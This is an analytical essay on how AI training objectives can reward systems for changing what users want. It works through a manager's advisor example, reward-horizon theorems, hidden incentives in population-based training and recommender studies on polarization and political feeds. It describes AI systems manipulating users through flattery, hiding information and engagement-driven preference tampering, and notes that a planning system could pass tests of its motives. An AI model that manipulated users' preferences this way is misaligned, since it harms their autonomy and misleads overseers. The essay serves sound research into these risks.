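The formulas all use Mara's ratings, and the same ratings could come from a very different January. Suppose a colleague has falsely told her that the advisor reports managers' mistakes to head office, and she believes it. She rates the month of takeover at 2 because she spends it worrying. When no report appears, she stops worrying and finds that she likes not having to make the decisions. From then on she rates takeover at 9 and support at 4.

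All four ratings and the effect of takeover on her preference are the same as before, so each of the eight objectives gives the same answer as in the original example. But many readers who sided with the January Mara will now feel that she was the mistaken one. Initial reward and ParetoUD, which protected her before, would now leave her with a baseless fear for the whole year. Some people would still object that the advisor should have told her the truth and asked first. But they would be objecting to how it changed her mind, and few would say that she really wanted a year of support.

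The numbers can be identical because θ covers everything that affects a person's ratings, including her beliefs. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should not normally count as a change of preference. But they note that current methods for learning preferences from ratings do not separate the two, and that separating them would also require value judgements.

Their two stories make the point formally. One is about Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI personal trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want the nudges then, but once she has energy, she wants them even for times when she will be tired again. Both stories have the same states, actions, transitions and ratings. If the right thing is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, no formula based only on this structure can be right about both, because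 it has to treat them alike.

The argument depends on an incomplete model, since a fuller one could record that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues concede this, but reply that in open-ended settings developers cannot list in advance everything that matters to whether a change is acceptable. A social media feed, for example, might influence people's hobbies, travel and politics all at once. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar position on people whose moral preferences change over time. It argues that whether an AI should follow their latest preferences, earlier ones or some combination depends on why the preferences changed. The AI should probably follow later choices that reflect a considered view, but not those people make because they have merely stopped considering all the information in front of them.

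Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive standard of optimal behaviour when preferences change. Developers have to choose between conservative systems, which risk favouring inaction, and systems built on contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Their conclusion is about formulas meant to work everywhere, and Mara's two stories suggest that particular cases are often much easier to judge once people know how an advisor changed someone's mind.

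### Which objective fits which view

Two kinds of argument support the claim that Mara's advisor is intent-aligned, and they rely on different objectives. The first is based on either her satisfaction over the year, which corresponds to real-time reward, or her approval in December, which corresponds to final reward. Both objectives favour the January takeover. The second is based on respect for her present wishes, which is closer to myopic reward or to the version of initial reward that plans afresh each month. Under either of those, an advisor already making her decisions in July would continue, but it would not have taken over in January.

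Myopic reward therefore also fits the timing argument on the other side, that the advisor acted in January against what Mara wanted in January. People who defend the arrangement in July and people who condemn how it began could consistently accept the same objective. Initial reward goes further than the timing argument, because it would still hold Mara to her January wish after she had changed her mind on her own. It suits cases like Alice's, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests, better than Mara's, who made no such request.

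Natural-shifts reward, which counts a new wish only if the person would have developed it anyway, is closest to Galbraith's complaint about producers who create the wants they satisfy. Takeover keeps 24 points under both his argument and this objective. Constrained real-time reward turns the same complaint into a prohibition. ParetoUD resembles Dixit and Norman's test, which judges advertising by both old and new tastes. Mara's old and new tastes conflict, so ParetoUD leaves her situation unchanged.

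None of the eight objectives captures the view that which moment's preferences the advisor should serve depends on how her wish was formed. The advisor that used figures and the one that used late-night messages took the same actions and earned the same ratings, so every formula scores them equally. Privileged reward could use the view's tests to decide which preference to trust, but then the tests alone would determine the answer.

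Carroll and colleagues mention an extension that comes closer. In their model, people rate the advisor's actions but can't directly rate a change in their own preferences. If they could, Mara might in January rate being persuaded by figures at 0 and being worn down by messages at night at −30. Real-time reward would then give the first advisor 101 and the second 71, one point less than it would give a year of support.

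## When training rewards changing what users want

Under real-time reward, the January takeover earns the advisor 101 points and a year of support earns 72, although nobody instructed it to change what Mara wants. Whether training rewards such influence depends on the details of the training, especially how far ahead the reward extends. Even if training rewarded influence, the advisor may not be trying to influence anyone.

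### Influence compared with doing nothing

Judging whether a system influenced someone requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy as their baseline, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it makes any course the person's preferences could take more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the person.

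This definition is strict because it requires every one of the best policies to influence the user. If Mara had rated the January takeover at −27, constant takeover and constant support would both earn 72. One of these two best policies would not influence her, so there would be no influence incentive, although training could just as easily produce the other.

The definition is broad in that it includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system whose reward depends only on how random its actions are. If random actions happen to change what people want, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though nobody's preferences affect the reward. They chose the broad definition partly because they doubt that accidental influence is usually harmless.

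### The path through Mara's preferences

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a related concept, the instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has this incentive on a variable if controlling that variable is a means of getting reward. They look for such incentives in causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for the system's decision and its reward.

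Mara's diagram needs four nodes. The decision is the advisor's policy for the whole year, treated as a single choice because the results of Everitt and colleagues cover only diagrams with one decision. The reward is the sum of her ratings. The other nodes are her January preference and her preference from February onwards. The arrows run:

- from the policy to the ratings, since she rates support and takeover differently;
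- from the policy to her later preference, since a takeover changes it;
- from her later preference to the ratings;
- from her January preference to both the ratings and her later preference.

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. In Mara's diagram, one such path goes from the policy through her later preference to her ratings. No arrow leads from the policy to her January preference, which she had before the advisor arrived. The advisor would earn 108 instead of 101 if it could set that preference as well, but it can't, so it has no instrumental control incentive on it.

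The path shows only that an incentive is possible, and whether there is one depends on the numbers. To test for one, we keep the advisor's actions the same but let the preference develop as it would have under a different policy. If the advisor took over all year but Mara's preference developed as it would have under support, the total would be only 24. The other 77 points, which we would discount if we followed Galbraith's argument, reach the advisor only through her changed preference.

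An influence incentive and an instrumental control incentive can each exist without the other. If Mara would rate takeover at only 5 once she had changed, constant support would earn the most, so there would be no influence incentive. Her preference would still affect the advisor's score, because a year of support would earn 6 + 11 × 4 = 50 instead of 72 if something else changed her mind in January. The advisor would therefore have an instrumental control incentive, in this case to keep her as she was. Conversely, the system whose reward depends on randomness can have an influence incentive without any path from preferences to reward.

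Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is, and that whoever draws a diagram must know what causes what. Mara's example specifies both the strength of the incentive and the causes. But a developer who did not know that a month of takeover changes managers' preferences would leave out the crucial arrow between the two.

### How many months count

A system's horizon is the number of future steps whose reward it is trained to take into account. If Mara's advisor has a horizon of *H* months, constant support earns 6*H*. Constant takeover earns 2 in the first month and 9 in each later month, for a total of 2 + 9(*H* − 1) = 9*H* − 7.

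| Horizon in months | Constant support | Constant takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 12 | 72 | 101 |
| *H* | 6*H* | 9*H* − 7 |

Takeover earns more total reward than support over three months or longer. When takeover is better, starting immediately is best, because each month of delay replaces a reward of 9 with a reward of 6. No mixture of support and takeover earns more than the better of two policies, always supporting or taking over immediately.

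A lower rating for the first takeover or a smaller gain afterwards delays this turning point but does not remove it. If Mara had rated the January takeover at −100, takeover would win from 37 months on. If she had rated it at 2 but had come to rate later takeovers at only 6.1, takeover would win from 42 months on.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for settings with finitely many states, no chance events and two possible preferences, where a particular action permanently moves the person from one preference to the other. If the long-run average reward per step that the system can earn after the change is higher, by some margin, than the best it can earn without ever causing the change, then every optimal policy under real-time reward causes the change once the horizon is long enough.

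The proof starts from a policy that changes the person's preference as quickly as possible and then does what earns the higher average reward. The steps before the change do not affect the long-run average, however badly the person rates them. So this policy has a higher average than any policy that leaves the preference alone, and its total reward also exceeds each such policy's beyond some horizon. There are finitely many such policies, so beyond the longest of these horizons its total is higher than that of every one of them.

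For Mara, the comparison is between 9 and 6. The condition depends only on how highly she rates things, so it can hold even when her department is doing worse. It is also quite weak, because a person need only be slightly easier to please after the change. Training can reward influence even if the change is temporary. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, returns to his old views whenever the system leaves him alone, but training still rewards the system for converting him.

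Many training methods discount future rewards instead of using a sharp cut-off, multiplying each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. If Mara's arrangement had no end date, support would be worth 6/(1 − γ) and takeover would be worth (2 + 7γ)/(1 − γ). Takeover is worth more when γ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. At γ = 0 the system is myopic.

A horizon can also mean how far ahead a system plans within a longer relationship. An advisor that stayed with Mara for years but always planned two months ahead would never take over, because it would always be comparing 12 with 11. An advisor that planned for a whole year would take over in January. If that advisor arrived in November, with only two months left, it would support her until the end.

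### Influence that pays at once

A short training horizon rules out some kinds of influence. If changing a person's mind takes ten steps, a system trained over five cannot learn to do it, and one trained over eleven may lose more reward than it gains by doing it. This seems to be a reason for developers to keep horizons short.

Clickbait is the standard counterexample. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers all later rewards. A recommender with a one-step horizon therefore shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

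Mara's version of clickbait would be a takeover that she enjoyed and rated 7 in January, but that left her so disappointed by February that she rated everything the advisor did 3. Takeover would score higher than support over one month (7 to 6) but lower over two (10 to 12).

Lengthening the horizon can also introduce other kinds of influence. A recommender that learned to avoid clickbait when trained on a two-week horizon might build a compulsive habit in its users when trained on a two-month one. Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which influence is optimal only for horizons between 6 and 15 steps. The person rates the first two steps of influence at −10 each and the following ones at 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone scores 1 per step. They also construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and never for an even one. They don't expect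 to meet anything so contrived in practice, but it means that no horizon is safe in general.

In some cases no horizon helps. Suppose Mara likes takeover from the start and rates the first month at 7, then comes to rate takeover at 9 and support at 4, as before. Takeover earns 9*H* − 2, which is more than 6*H* at every horizon, including a single month.

With a horizon of one month, this advisor has an influence incentive but no instrumental control incentive on Mara's later preference. Her February ratings don't count, so that preference can't affect the reward. The advisor takes over because she likes it now, and her liking it more later is a side effect. The timing argument doesn't apply either, since her own ratings show that she already prefers takeover in January. Any remaining objection must be to the side effect itself, perhaps because nobody warned her about it.

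### Incentives that a training method reveals

A developer who wants a short horizon may also fail to get one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, before chat assistants were in wide use. They focused on algorithms that change the data they later receive, as a recommender does when it changes its users' interests.

In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *hidden* from a system if the system would not learn the behaviour more often than by chance, however long it trained, and *revealed* otherwise. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a model could score better by fitting itself to the questions in its test set. Developers keep the test set out of training, so the incentive is present but hidden.

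To find out which training methods keep incentives hidden, Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests", tiny environments in which a system can do better by changing what happens later. One is a prediction task. The other adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, by having an agent play against its own previous move. The agent receives these rewards:

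| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but reduces the next step's reward by one point. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −½. The agent was supposed to care only about the present, so it passed the test by defecting. Cooperation, like the January takeover, involves a loss now that leads to higher rewards later.

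With a standard reinforcement learning method and γ set to 0, the agents passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as learning speed. Each agent still learned only from its present reward. But agents inclined to cooperate had usually cooperated at the previous step too, so they tended to score higher, and the method copied them. In large populations, cooperation often became dominant. Shorter intervals also made failure more common, because they gave the method more chances to select.

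Selection between agents was not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, on its own, again with γ at 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, and defection after defection, worth −½. Its estimates for the two actions stayed close together, although defecting would always have earned a higher immediate reward.

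The same error could occur with advisors. Suppose 50 managers have had takeover for some time and rate it 9. Another 50 still prefer to decide for themselves. Of these, 45 receive support and rate it 6, while five are in their first month of takeover and rate it 2. Takeover then averages about 8.4 and support averages 6. An advisor that could not tell the two groups apart would conclude that takeover was better for everybody and start converting the remaining managers, without looking even one month ahead.

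Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. If an agent makes a sacrifice, the benefit then goes to whichever agent comes next. Swapping reduced cooperation to near the level of the agents trained without a population, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and a comparison at every step. Swapping did not work well in their simulated recommender. For Mara, it would mean a new advisor every month, so the one that took over in January would never receive her 9s. It would probably help less if all the advisors were copies of one model that learned from all their ratings together.

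These systems were very small. The agent in the game was a single number that set its probability of defecting. The experiments show that a developer can specify a myopic objective and get behaviour that isn't myopic, but not how often this happens in large models.

### A year's horizon, one month at a time

Carroll and colleagues describe another way a horizon can grow unnoticed. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, based on how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. That prediction depends on which videos the system will recommend afterwards, so the system was less myopic than it looked. Carroll and colleagues show that if a developer repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system trained over the long horizon from the start.

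Suppose an advisor picks each month's action by predicting the manager's total ratings for the rest of the year. Its developer trains it on many managers like Mara, with an occasional trial takeover.

1. At first the advisors normally give support. A manager who gets a trial takeover in January then has eleven months of support, which she now rates at 4, for a total of 2 + 11 × 4 = 46. Support all year earns 72, so the predictions still favour support in January. For managers who have already changed, however, they favour takeover.
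2. The retrained advisors support managers who want to make their own decisions and take over for those who don't. A trial takeover in January now leads to eleven months of takeover, for a total of 101.
3. After the next retraining, the advisors take over every manager's decisions in January.

At each stage, the advisor makes a prediction and takes the best action for the month. The second stage even seems considerate, since the advisor gives each group what it currently prefers. But this also means that training rewards converting people, because the advisor gets high ratings when it serves the new wishes it created.

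The result depends on good predictions, which are hard to make when users and content keep changing. Real recommenders also filter and reorder what they show. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect.

### How the training of assistants compares

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes current training as relying heavily on short-term signals, such as ratings of single responses and comparisons between pairs. These signals do not capture effects that build up over months. Some developers also train models on written principles, which reduces their dependence on ratings, but the paper notes that this method also generally judges isolated outputs. If the advisor were trained to maximize reward for only the current answer, the original January takeover would not increase its reward.

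A single answer can still be long enough to change the mind of the person who rates it. Because raters judge an answer after reading it, Carroll and colleagues compare this kind of training with final reward, under which takeover wins even within a single month, as well as with myopic reward. Suppose the advisor sends Mara a message arguing that managers who choose their own suppliers are wasting their talent. If the message persuades her, her rating of it reflects her new view. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information could all raise ratings in this way. Where the raters are paid annotators, training rewards persuading them, and it is an inference that the same habits would work on Mara.

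Training over longer tasks extends the horizon, but the source of the ratings also matters. Carroll and colleagues discuss one arrangement in which a developer first learns a user's preferences, then trains a chatbot over long simulated conversations, all scored by those preferences. This resembles initial reward, so the chatbot can't raise its score by making the user easier to please. If the developer instead trained on live users' reactions over many sessions, the ratings would change along with the users, as they do under real-time reward. Mara's original advisor needs both a horizon of at least three months and ratings that change as she does. An assistant that learned from a user's thumbs-up after each answer would have only the second, unless its developer retrained it to predict her satisfaction over the following months.

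Denton and colleagues want developers to use longer horizons, because ratings of single answers miss harms such as lost skills and weaker agency. This seems to conflict with the theorem, under which a longer horizon makes influence more attractive. The conflict disappears if changing the user's mind doesn't raise the long-term measure. For example, if an advisor were scored on whether Mara could still run her department in December, making her glad that she no longer had to run it wouldn't raise the score.

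Companies may well choose a different measure. Denton and colleagues report that when recommender platforms moved from clicks to "long-term value", they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the service. By that measure, an advisor does well when a manager can no longer do without it. Denton and colleagues also concede that long-term user studies are hard to scale up and that outcomes are hard to attribute to particular model behaviours. A developer who scores an advisor on a user's long-term good rather than her own ratings must also decide what is good for her, which they acknowledge raises the question of paternalism. Their paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiments, so it supports the claim that current training misses slow harms better than it supports any particular replacement.

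### Selected for a result without aiming at it

An influence incentive is a property of an objective in a given setting, whereas Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do. The agents in the adapted prisoner's dilemma show that training can reward influence on the future without the agents trying to exert it. Population-based training spread cooperation because of its effect on the next step, yet each agent was a single number, which cannot contain a plan or a prediction.

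Large language models are far more complex, and some of them may well plan ahead. The reward alone doesn't reveal whether they do, because advisors with quite different motives could all take over in January and earn 101:

- A planning advisor predicts that Mara will change and takes over in order to change her. It isn't trying to do what she wants, so it is not intent-aligned.
- A habitual advisor offers to take over whenever a manager hesitates, and takes silence for consent, because training favoured advisors that did so. It has no aims regarding her preferences. It is probably not intent-aligned either, but only because it isn't trying to find out what she wants.
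- A sincere advisor wants to do what Mara wants and has come to believe during training that managers want to be relieved of their decisions.

The sincere advisor is the most troubling case for Christiano's definition. In January it is wrong about Mara, but the definition excuses honest mistakes, so the advisor counts as intent-aligned. An assistant that makes an honest mistake would normally discover it and change course, but this advisor's mistaken belief becomes true, because a month of takeover leads Mara to want takeover. By February the advisor is right about her, and nothing she says from then on will correct it. Training could favour this belief for the same reason it favours the plan, since an advisor that acts on the belief earns 101. Thousands of sincere advisors could lead thousands of managers to want takeover, and each advisor would satisfy the definition.

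A defender of the definition could reply that an advisor really trying to do what Mara wanted would ask her first, as Christiano expects when the matter is important enough. That requirement is fair and would rule out the sincere advisor in the original example, where Mara would have said no, but it would not rule out an advisor whose training had also taught it to ask persuasively.

An advisor's behaviour can provide some evidence of its motive. A planning advisor that maximizes Mara's ratings should support her if it knows the arrangement will last only two months, and take over if it knows the arrangement will last three. A habitual advisor would probably take over in both cases. If Mara said in the first week of January that she hated the arrangement, the sincere advisor should stop, but the planning advisor would carry on because it had already allowed for her dislike. These tests are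 not conclusive, because training on contracts of many different lengths could teach a habitual advisor to treat short and long ones differently without any plan, and a planning advisor that expected such a test could pass it.

A developer also cannot infer good motives from the absence of an incentive. Krueger and colleagues point out that a behaviour may still occur incidentally when the incentive for it is hidden. A system may also fail to pursue an incentive that training has revealed, because it lacks the ability or the data, or by chance. An advisor that has never taken over anyone's decisions might be trying to do what its user wants, or it might not yet have learned that taking over is rewarded.

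## What studies of recommender systems found

Recommender systems choose the videos, articles or products that a website shows each user. They learn from what people click, and what people see can change what they later want to click. Studies of these systems bear on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that recommendations change what people want, that training rewards a system for causing that change, and that systems in use have learned to cause it.

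### A recommender that learned to polarize its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first circulated in 2021) used the term "user tampering" for a recommender manipulating a user's opinions to increase later engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew a causal influence diagram much like Mara's, with a path from each recommendation through the user's interests to her later clicks. They argued that nearly all leading recommenders based on reinforcement learning contain such a path, and built a simulation to test whether a system would exploit it.

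Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political articles in sequence and earns a point for each click. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation represents a user by her probability of clicking an article of each type. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two types. The "moderate left" user starts at 0.3 for left-wing, 0.25 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror them, and a centrist user starts at 0.4 for centrist articles and 0.2 for the others.

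Recommendations also change these users. Each time a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, her probability of clicking left-wing articles tends to grow, up to 0.75, and right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized, though they stress that the rule greatly simplifies it.

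With this rule, the recommender can get more clicks overall by first showing articles the user is unlikely to click. Suppose four right-wing articles were enough to raise the strong-left user's click probability from 0.4 to the ceiling of 0.75. The recommender could expect only 0.4 clicks from those four articles, but 26 × 0.75 = 19.5 from the rest, for a total of about 20. If it showed her only left-wing articles, it could expect 30 × 0.4 = 12.

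The recommender does not observe the probabilities, only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with a simple form of Q-learning because that form provably converges on the best policy, although the deep-learning version is more practical for companies. They then ran the trained system 10,000 times with each user.

The system first showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and their clicks revealed their leanings. In the second quarter of the run it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than at the start. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist user, whom no article could polarize, got mostly centrist articles throughout. The same three phases appeared with four users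 the system had not been trained on, and when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it several times, it settled on much the same policy each time.

The opposing articles in the second quarter correspond to Mara's January takeover. Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a test, under which a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to act differently in a world where its recommendations had no effect on preferences. In that world Mara's advisor would have learned to support her, so the January takeover counts as exploiting user tampering.

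Kasirzadeh and Evans also noted that a cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. They concluded that safer policies can do about as well. But the cruder policy also polarizes users by accident, because ten random articles include about three from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it may do so occasionally. A recommender that never showed the strong-left user an opposing article could expect at most 12 clicks from her, and that limit would be a better basis for estimating how many clicks are lost by not polarizing her.

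### Remedies that did not transfer

Kasirzadeh and Evans examined four of the remedies that researchers had proposed for reward tampering, a related problem in which a system interferes with the function that computes its own reward. They argued against using these remedies for recommenders but did not test them in the simulation.

Three of the remedies work only if the thing the system is supposed to serve has no effect on what the system observes next. For a recommender, that would mean a user's interests had no effect on her clicks. A designer could hide the clicks from the system, but then it could not learn which recommendations succeed. Mara's advisor has the same problem with her ratings.

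The fourth remedy is to learn a user's preferences at the start and then reward the system for the engagement those initial preferences predict, whatever she actually clicks. This is close to initial reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it more promising but unfinished, because it too ignores changes that users make on their own. They thought that fixing this would require researchers to understand how preferences change without a recommender and how to tell such changes from tampering.

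Work on reward tampering assumes a correct target that the system's actions cannot alter. But a system can influence its user's preferences, so a remedy that relies on protecting a fixed target does not apply to them.

### Estimating a shift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked on the question that Kasirzadeh and Evans left open. They proposed that, before releasing a new recommender, a company should estimate how the system would change users' preferences, judge those changes, and train the system to avoid the worrying ones.

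Preferences are hard to estimate because a company sees only people's choices. The 2022 method trains a neural network on past records of the menus users saw and the items they picked. From a user's history, the network estimates a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. A fixed rule turns those preferences into a probability for each item on the next menu, and training adjusts the network until it predicts the actual choices well, which requires it to track how preferences change. The network can then forecast the effects of a recommender that nobody has used yet. The new recommender offers a menu, the network simulates a choice, the choice is added to the history, and the cycle repeats.

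Carroll and colleagues tested the forecasts on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The simulation represents a taste as a direction on a circle. An item scores 1 if it matches a user's taste exactly, 0 if it is at a right angle to it, and −1 if it is in the opposite direction. Users begin near 130° and gradually adjust their tastes to suit what they expect their feed to contain, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. Users choose more predictably when their tastes are around 80°, and even more predictably around 270°. A recommender can satisfy them more reliably in those regions, just as Mara's advisor can earn 9 from her only after she has changed.

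The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten choices each, and its estimates were almost as good as those of a method that was given the true rules.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

Because it is hard to specify which preference changes are bad, Carroll and colleagues chose two "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust and flagged any large departure from them. In the first, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, they develop "naturally", which the researchers define as how they would develop under a recommender that shows random content. Ideally, natural development would be that of a person who could see everything available and fully control how her own tastes changed, but nobody can collect data from such a person.

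Each item a user chooses then gets three scores, based on her current, initial, and natural preferences. The penalty grows with the gap between the first score and the other two. This is mathematically equivalent to rewarding the recommender for a weighted sum of the three scores, which Carroll and colleagues weighted equally.

The table shows their main results, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. Some totals differ from the sum of their parts by 0.01 or 0.02 because of rounding.

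| Recommender | Score by current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by about 31%, from 5.71 to 7.49, by concentrating users' tastes in one region of the circle, far from where they began. With random content, their tastes would have drifted towards the other region. Judged by users' initial tastes, the content they consumed under the long-horizon recommender had a value of about zero. For example, a user whose tastes have moved from 130° to 270° enjoys items that she would have scored at −0.77 before the shift. The myopic recommender, which has a short horizon, pushed users' tastes in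 the same direction, but less strongly.

The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's score, as judged by initial preferences, from −0.08 to 6.21, and lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30% and leaves the system less engaging than the plain myopic one. A company that sells advertising would probably consider that a substantial loss.

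They also trained a penalized recommender entirely on users simulated by the network, as a company would have to do if it did not want to experiment on real people. Scored by the true preferences, its sum was 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalized system trained the same way. Scored by the network, the unpenalized system's sum was 7.17. The network still ranked the two systems correctly, but a company that used it to evaluate only the unpenalized system would have thought that system about twice as good as it was.

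Carroll and colleagues say that they chose their setting so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that real settings may not have this property. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built the exploitable effect into their simulated users. Both simulations show that ordinary training methods will find and use such an effect if it exists, but not how common or strong it is outside the simulation.

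The two kinds of safe shift reappeared in the later work on the dynamic-reward model, as initial reward and natural-shifts reward.

### The penalty applied to Mara

For Mara, the natural course is again a year of support. A year of takeover scores 101 by her current preferences, 24 by her initial ones and 24 by her natural ones, for a total of 149. A year of support scores 72 by each of the three, for a total of 216, so the penalized advisor supports her.

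A longer horizon would not change this, because a month of takeover adds 9 + 2 + 2 = 13 to the total once Mara has changed, while a month of support adds 18 if she has not. The weights matter more. If the two extra scores counted for less than about 0.30 each, against 1 for current preferences, takeover would have the higher total over 12 months. With no end date, the threshold is 0.375. A developer would have to choose the weights without knowing the ratings in advance, and commercial pressure would favor low weights.

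The natural score allows for changes that the advisor did not cause. If a promotion would have led Mara to prefer delegating from July anyway, support until July followed by takeover scores 90 by her current preferences, 48 by her initial ones and 90 by her natural ones, for a total of 228. Support all year scores 192 and immediate takeover 191. The advisor therefore waits until July and then takes over, even though her initial preferences count against it.

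The penalty works less well if Mara has already changed. Suppose an earlier advisor took over in January and a penalized one replaces it in February, with the same baseline. Takeover is now worth 13 a month, and support is worth 4 + 6 + 6 = 16. The new advisor would hand Mara her decisions back and keep doing so all year, although she would rate every month of it at 4. People who think the original takeover was wrong may welcome this as a correction, but anyone who thinks Mara's present wishes deserve respect will object that two scores based on her earlier preferences outweigh the one based on her current preferences. Carroll and colleagues combined the three scores partly to avoid a system that keeps preferences static, but this fails here because the initial and natural scores are identical.

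### Ratings that follow the recommendation

In both simulations, recommendations change preferences because the researchers built that effect into the model. Experiments are needed to test whether recommendations also change real people's preferences, and the laboratory evidence goes back more than a decade.

Many websites show a prediction of how much a user will like something, such as four stars out of five. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether these predictions affect how much people say they liked something. In the first two of their three experiments, participants watched a television programme and rated it straight afterwards. The researchers assigned the predictions at random in the first experiment, which 216 people completed. In the second, a working recommender computed a prediction for each person,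 and the researchers raised or lowered it. The third used jokes, and the researchers altered the predictions each participant saw by different amounts. An earlier version of the paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), describes the design in more detail.

People's ratings moved towards the predicted rating they had seen, and the shift grew roughly linearly with how much the researchers had altered the prediction. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from a given value and adjust too little. The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so they weren't simply copying a number. Faulty memory can't explain the result either, because they had only just watched the programme.

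It is less clear whether anyone's preferences changed. A follow-up, *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, treats the pull on ratings as a distortion of what people report and tries to remove it afterwards. On that view, a viewer who gives four stars instead of three may have enjoyed the programme no more than she would have anyway. Similarly, if Mara's advisor told her each month that managers like her were rating the arrangement at 9, her rating might rise without any change in what she wanted. The advisor's reward would still go up, and someone reading her ratings could not tell whether her preferences had changed.

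What people will pay is harder to dismiss as a distorted report of their preferences. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports that randomly assigned recommendations changed what people would pay for digital songs, even after controlling for their own preferences. *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), a news item from the Carlson School, where some of the researchers worked, says each extra star raised the price people would pay by 10–15%. But someone who has not heard a song may sensibly take a high rating as evidence that she will like it. She would then pay more because of a belief about the song, without any change in her taste in music.

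### Feeds and political opinions

Larger experiments have looked at political opinions. The most informative is a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active users in the United States for seven weeks to either a chronological feed or X's algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts for each user. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right*.

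*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al.) found that people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative in their opinions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. They also became more likely to follow conservative activists (Nature Asia, 2026). The study detected no effect on partisanship.

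Almost nothing changed for people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that "switching the algorithm on shifted opinions, but switching it off did not reverse them" (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). This suggests that a feed can have a lasting effect, but the comparison is between different people. Those who lost the algorithm had been using it before the experiment, and they may differ in other ways from people who had settled on a chronological feed.

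The asymmetry could also explain an earlier null result. In a study with Meta during the 2020 US election, switching off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes, as Bocconi University notes. Such experiments could not determine whether the algorithm had already had its effect before they started, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Alternatively, Facebook's algorithm may never have had much effect on opinions, and an experiment that only switches a feed off cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

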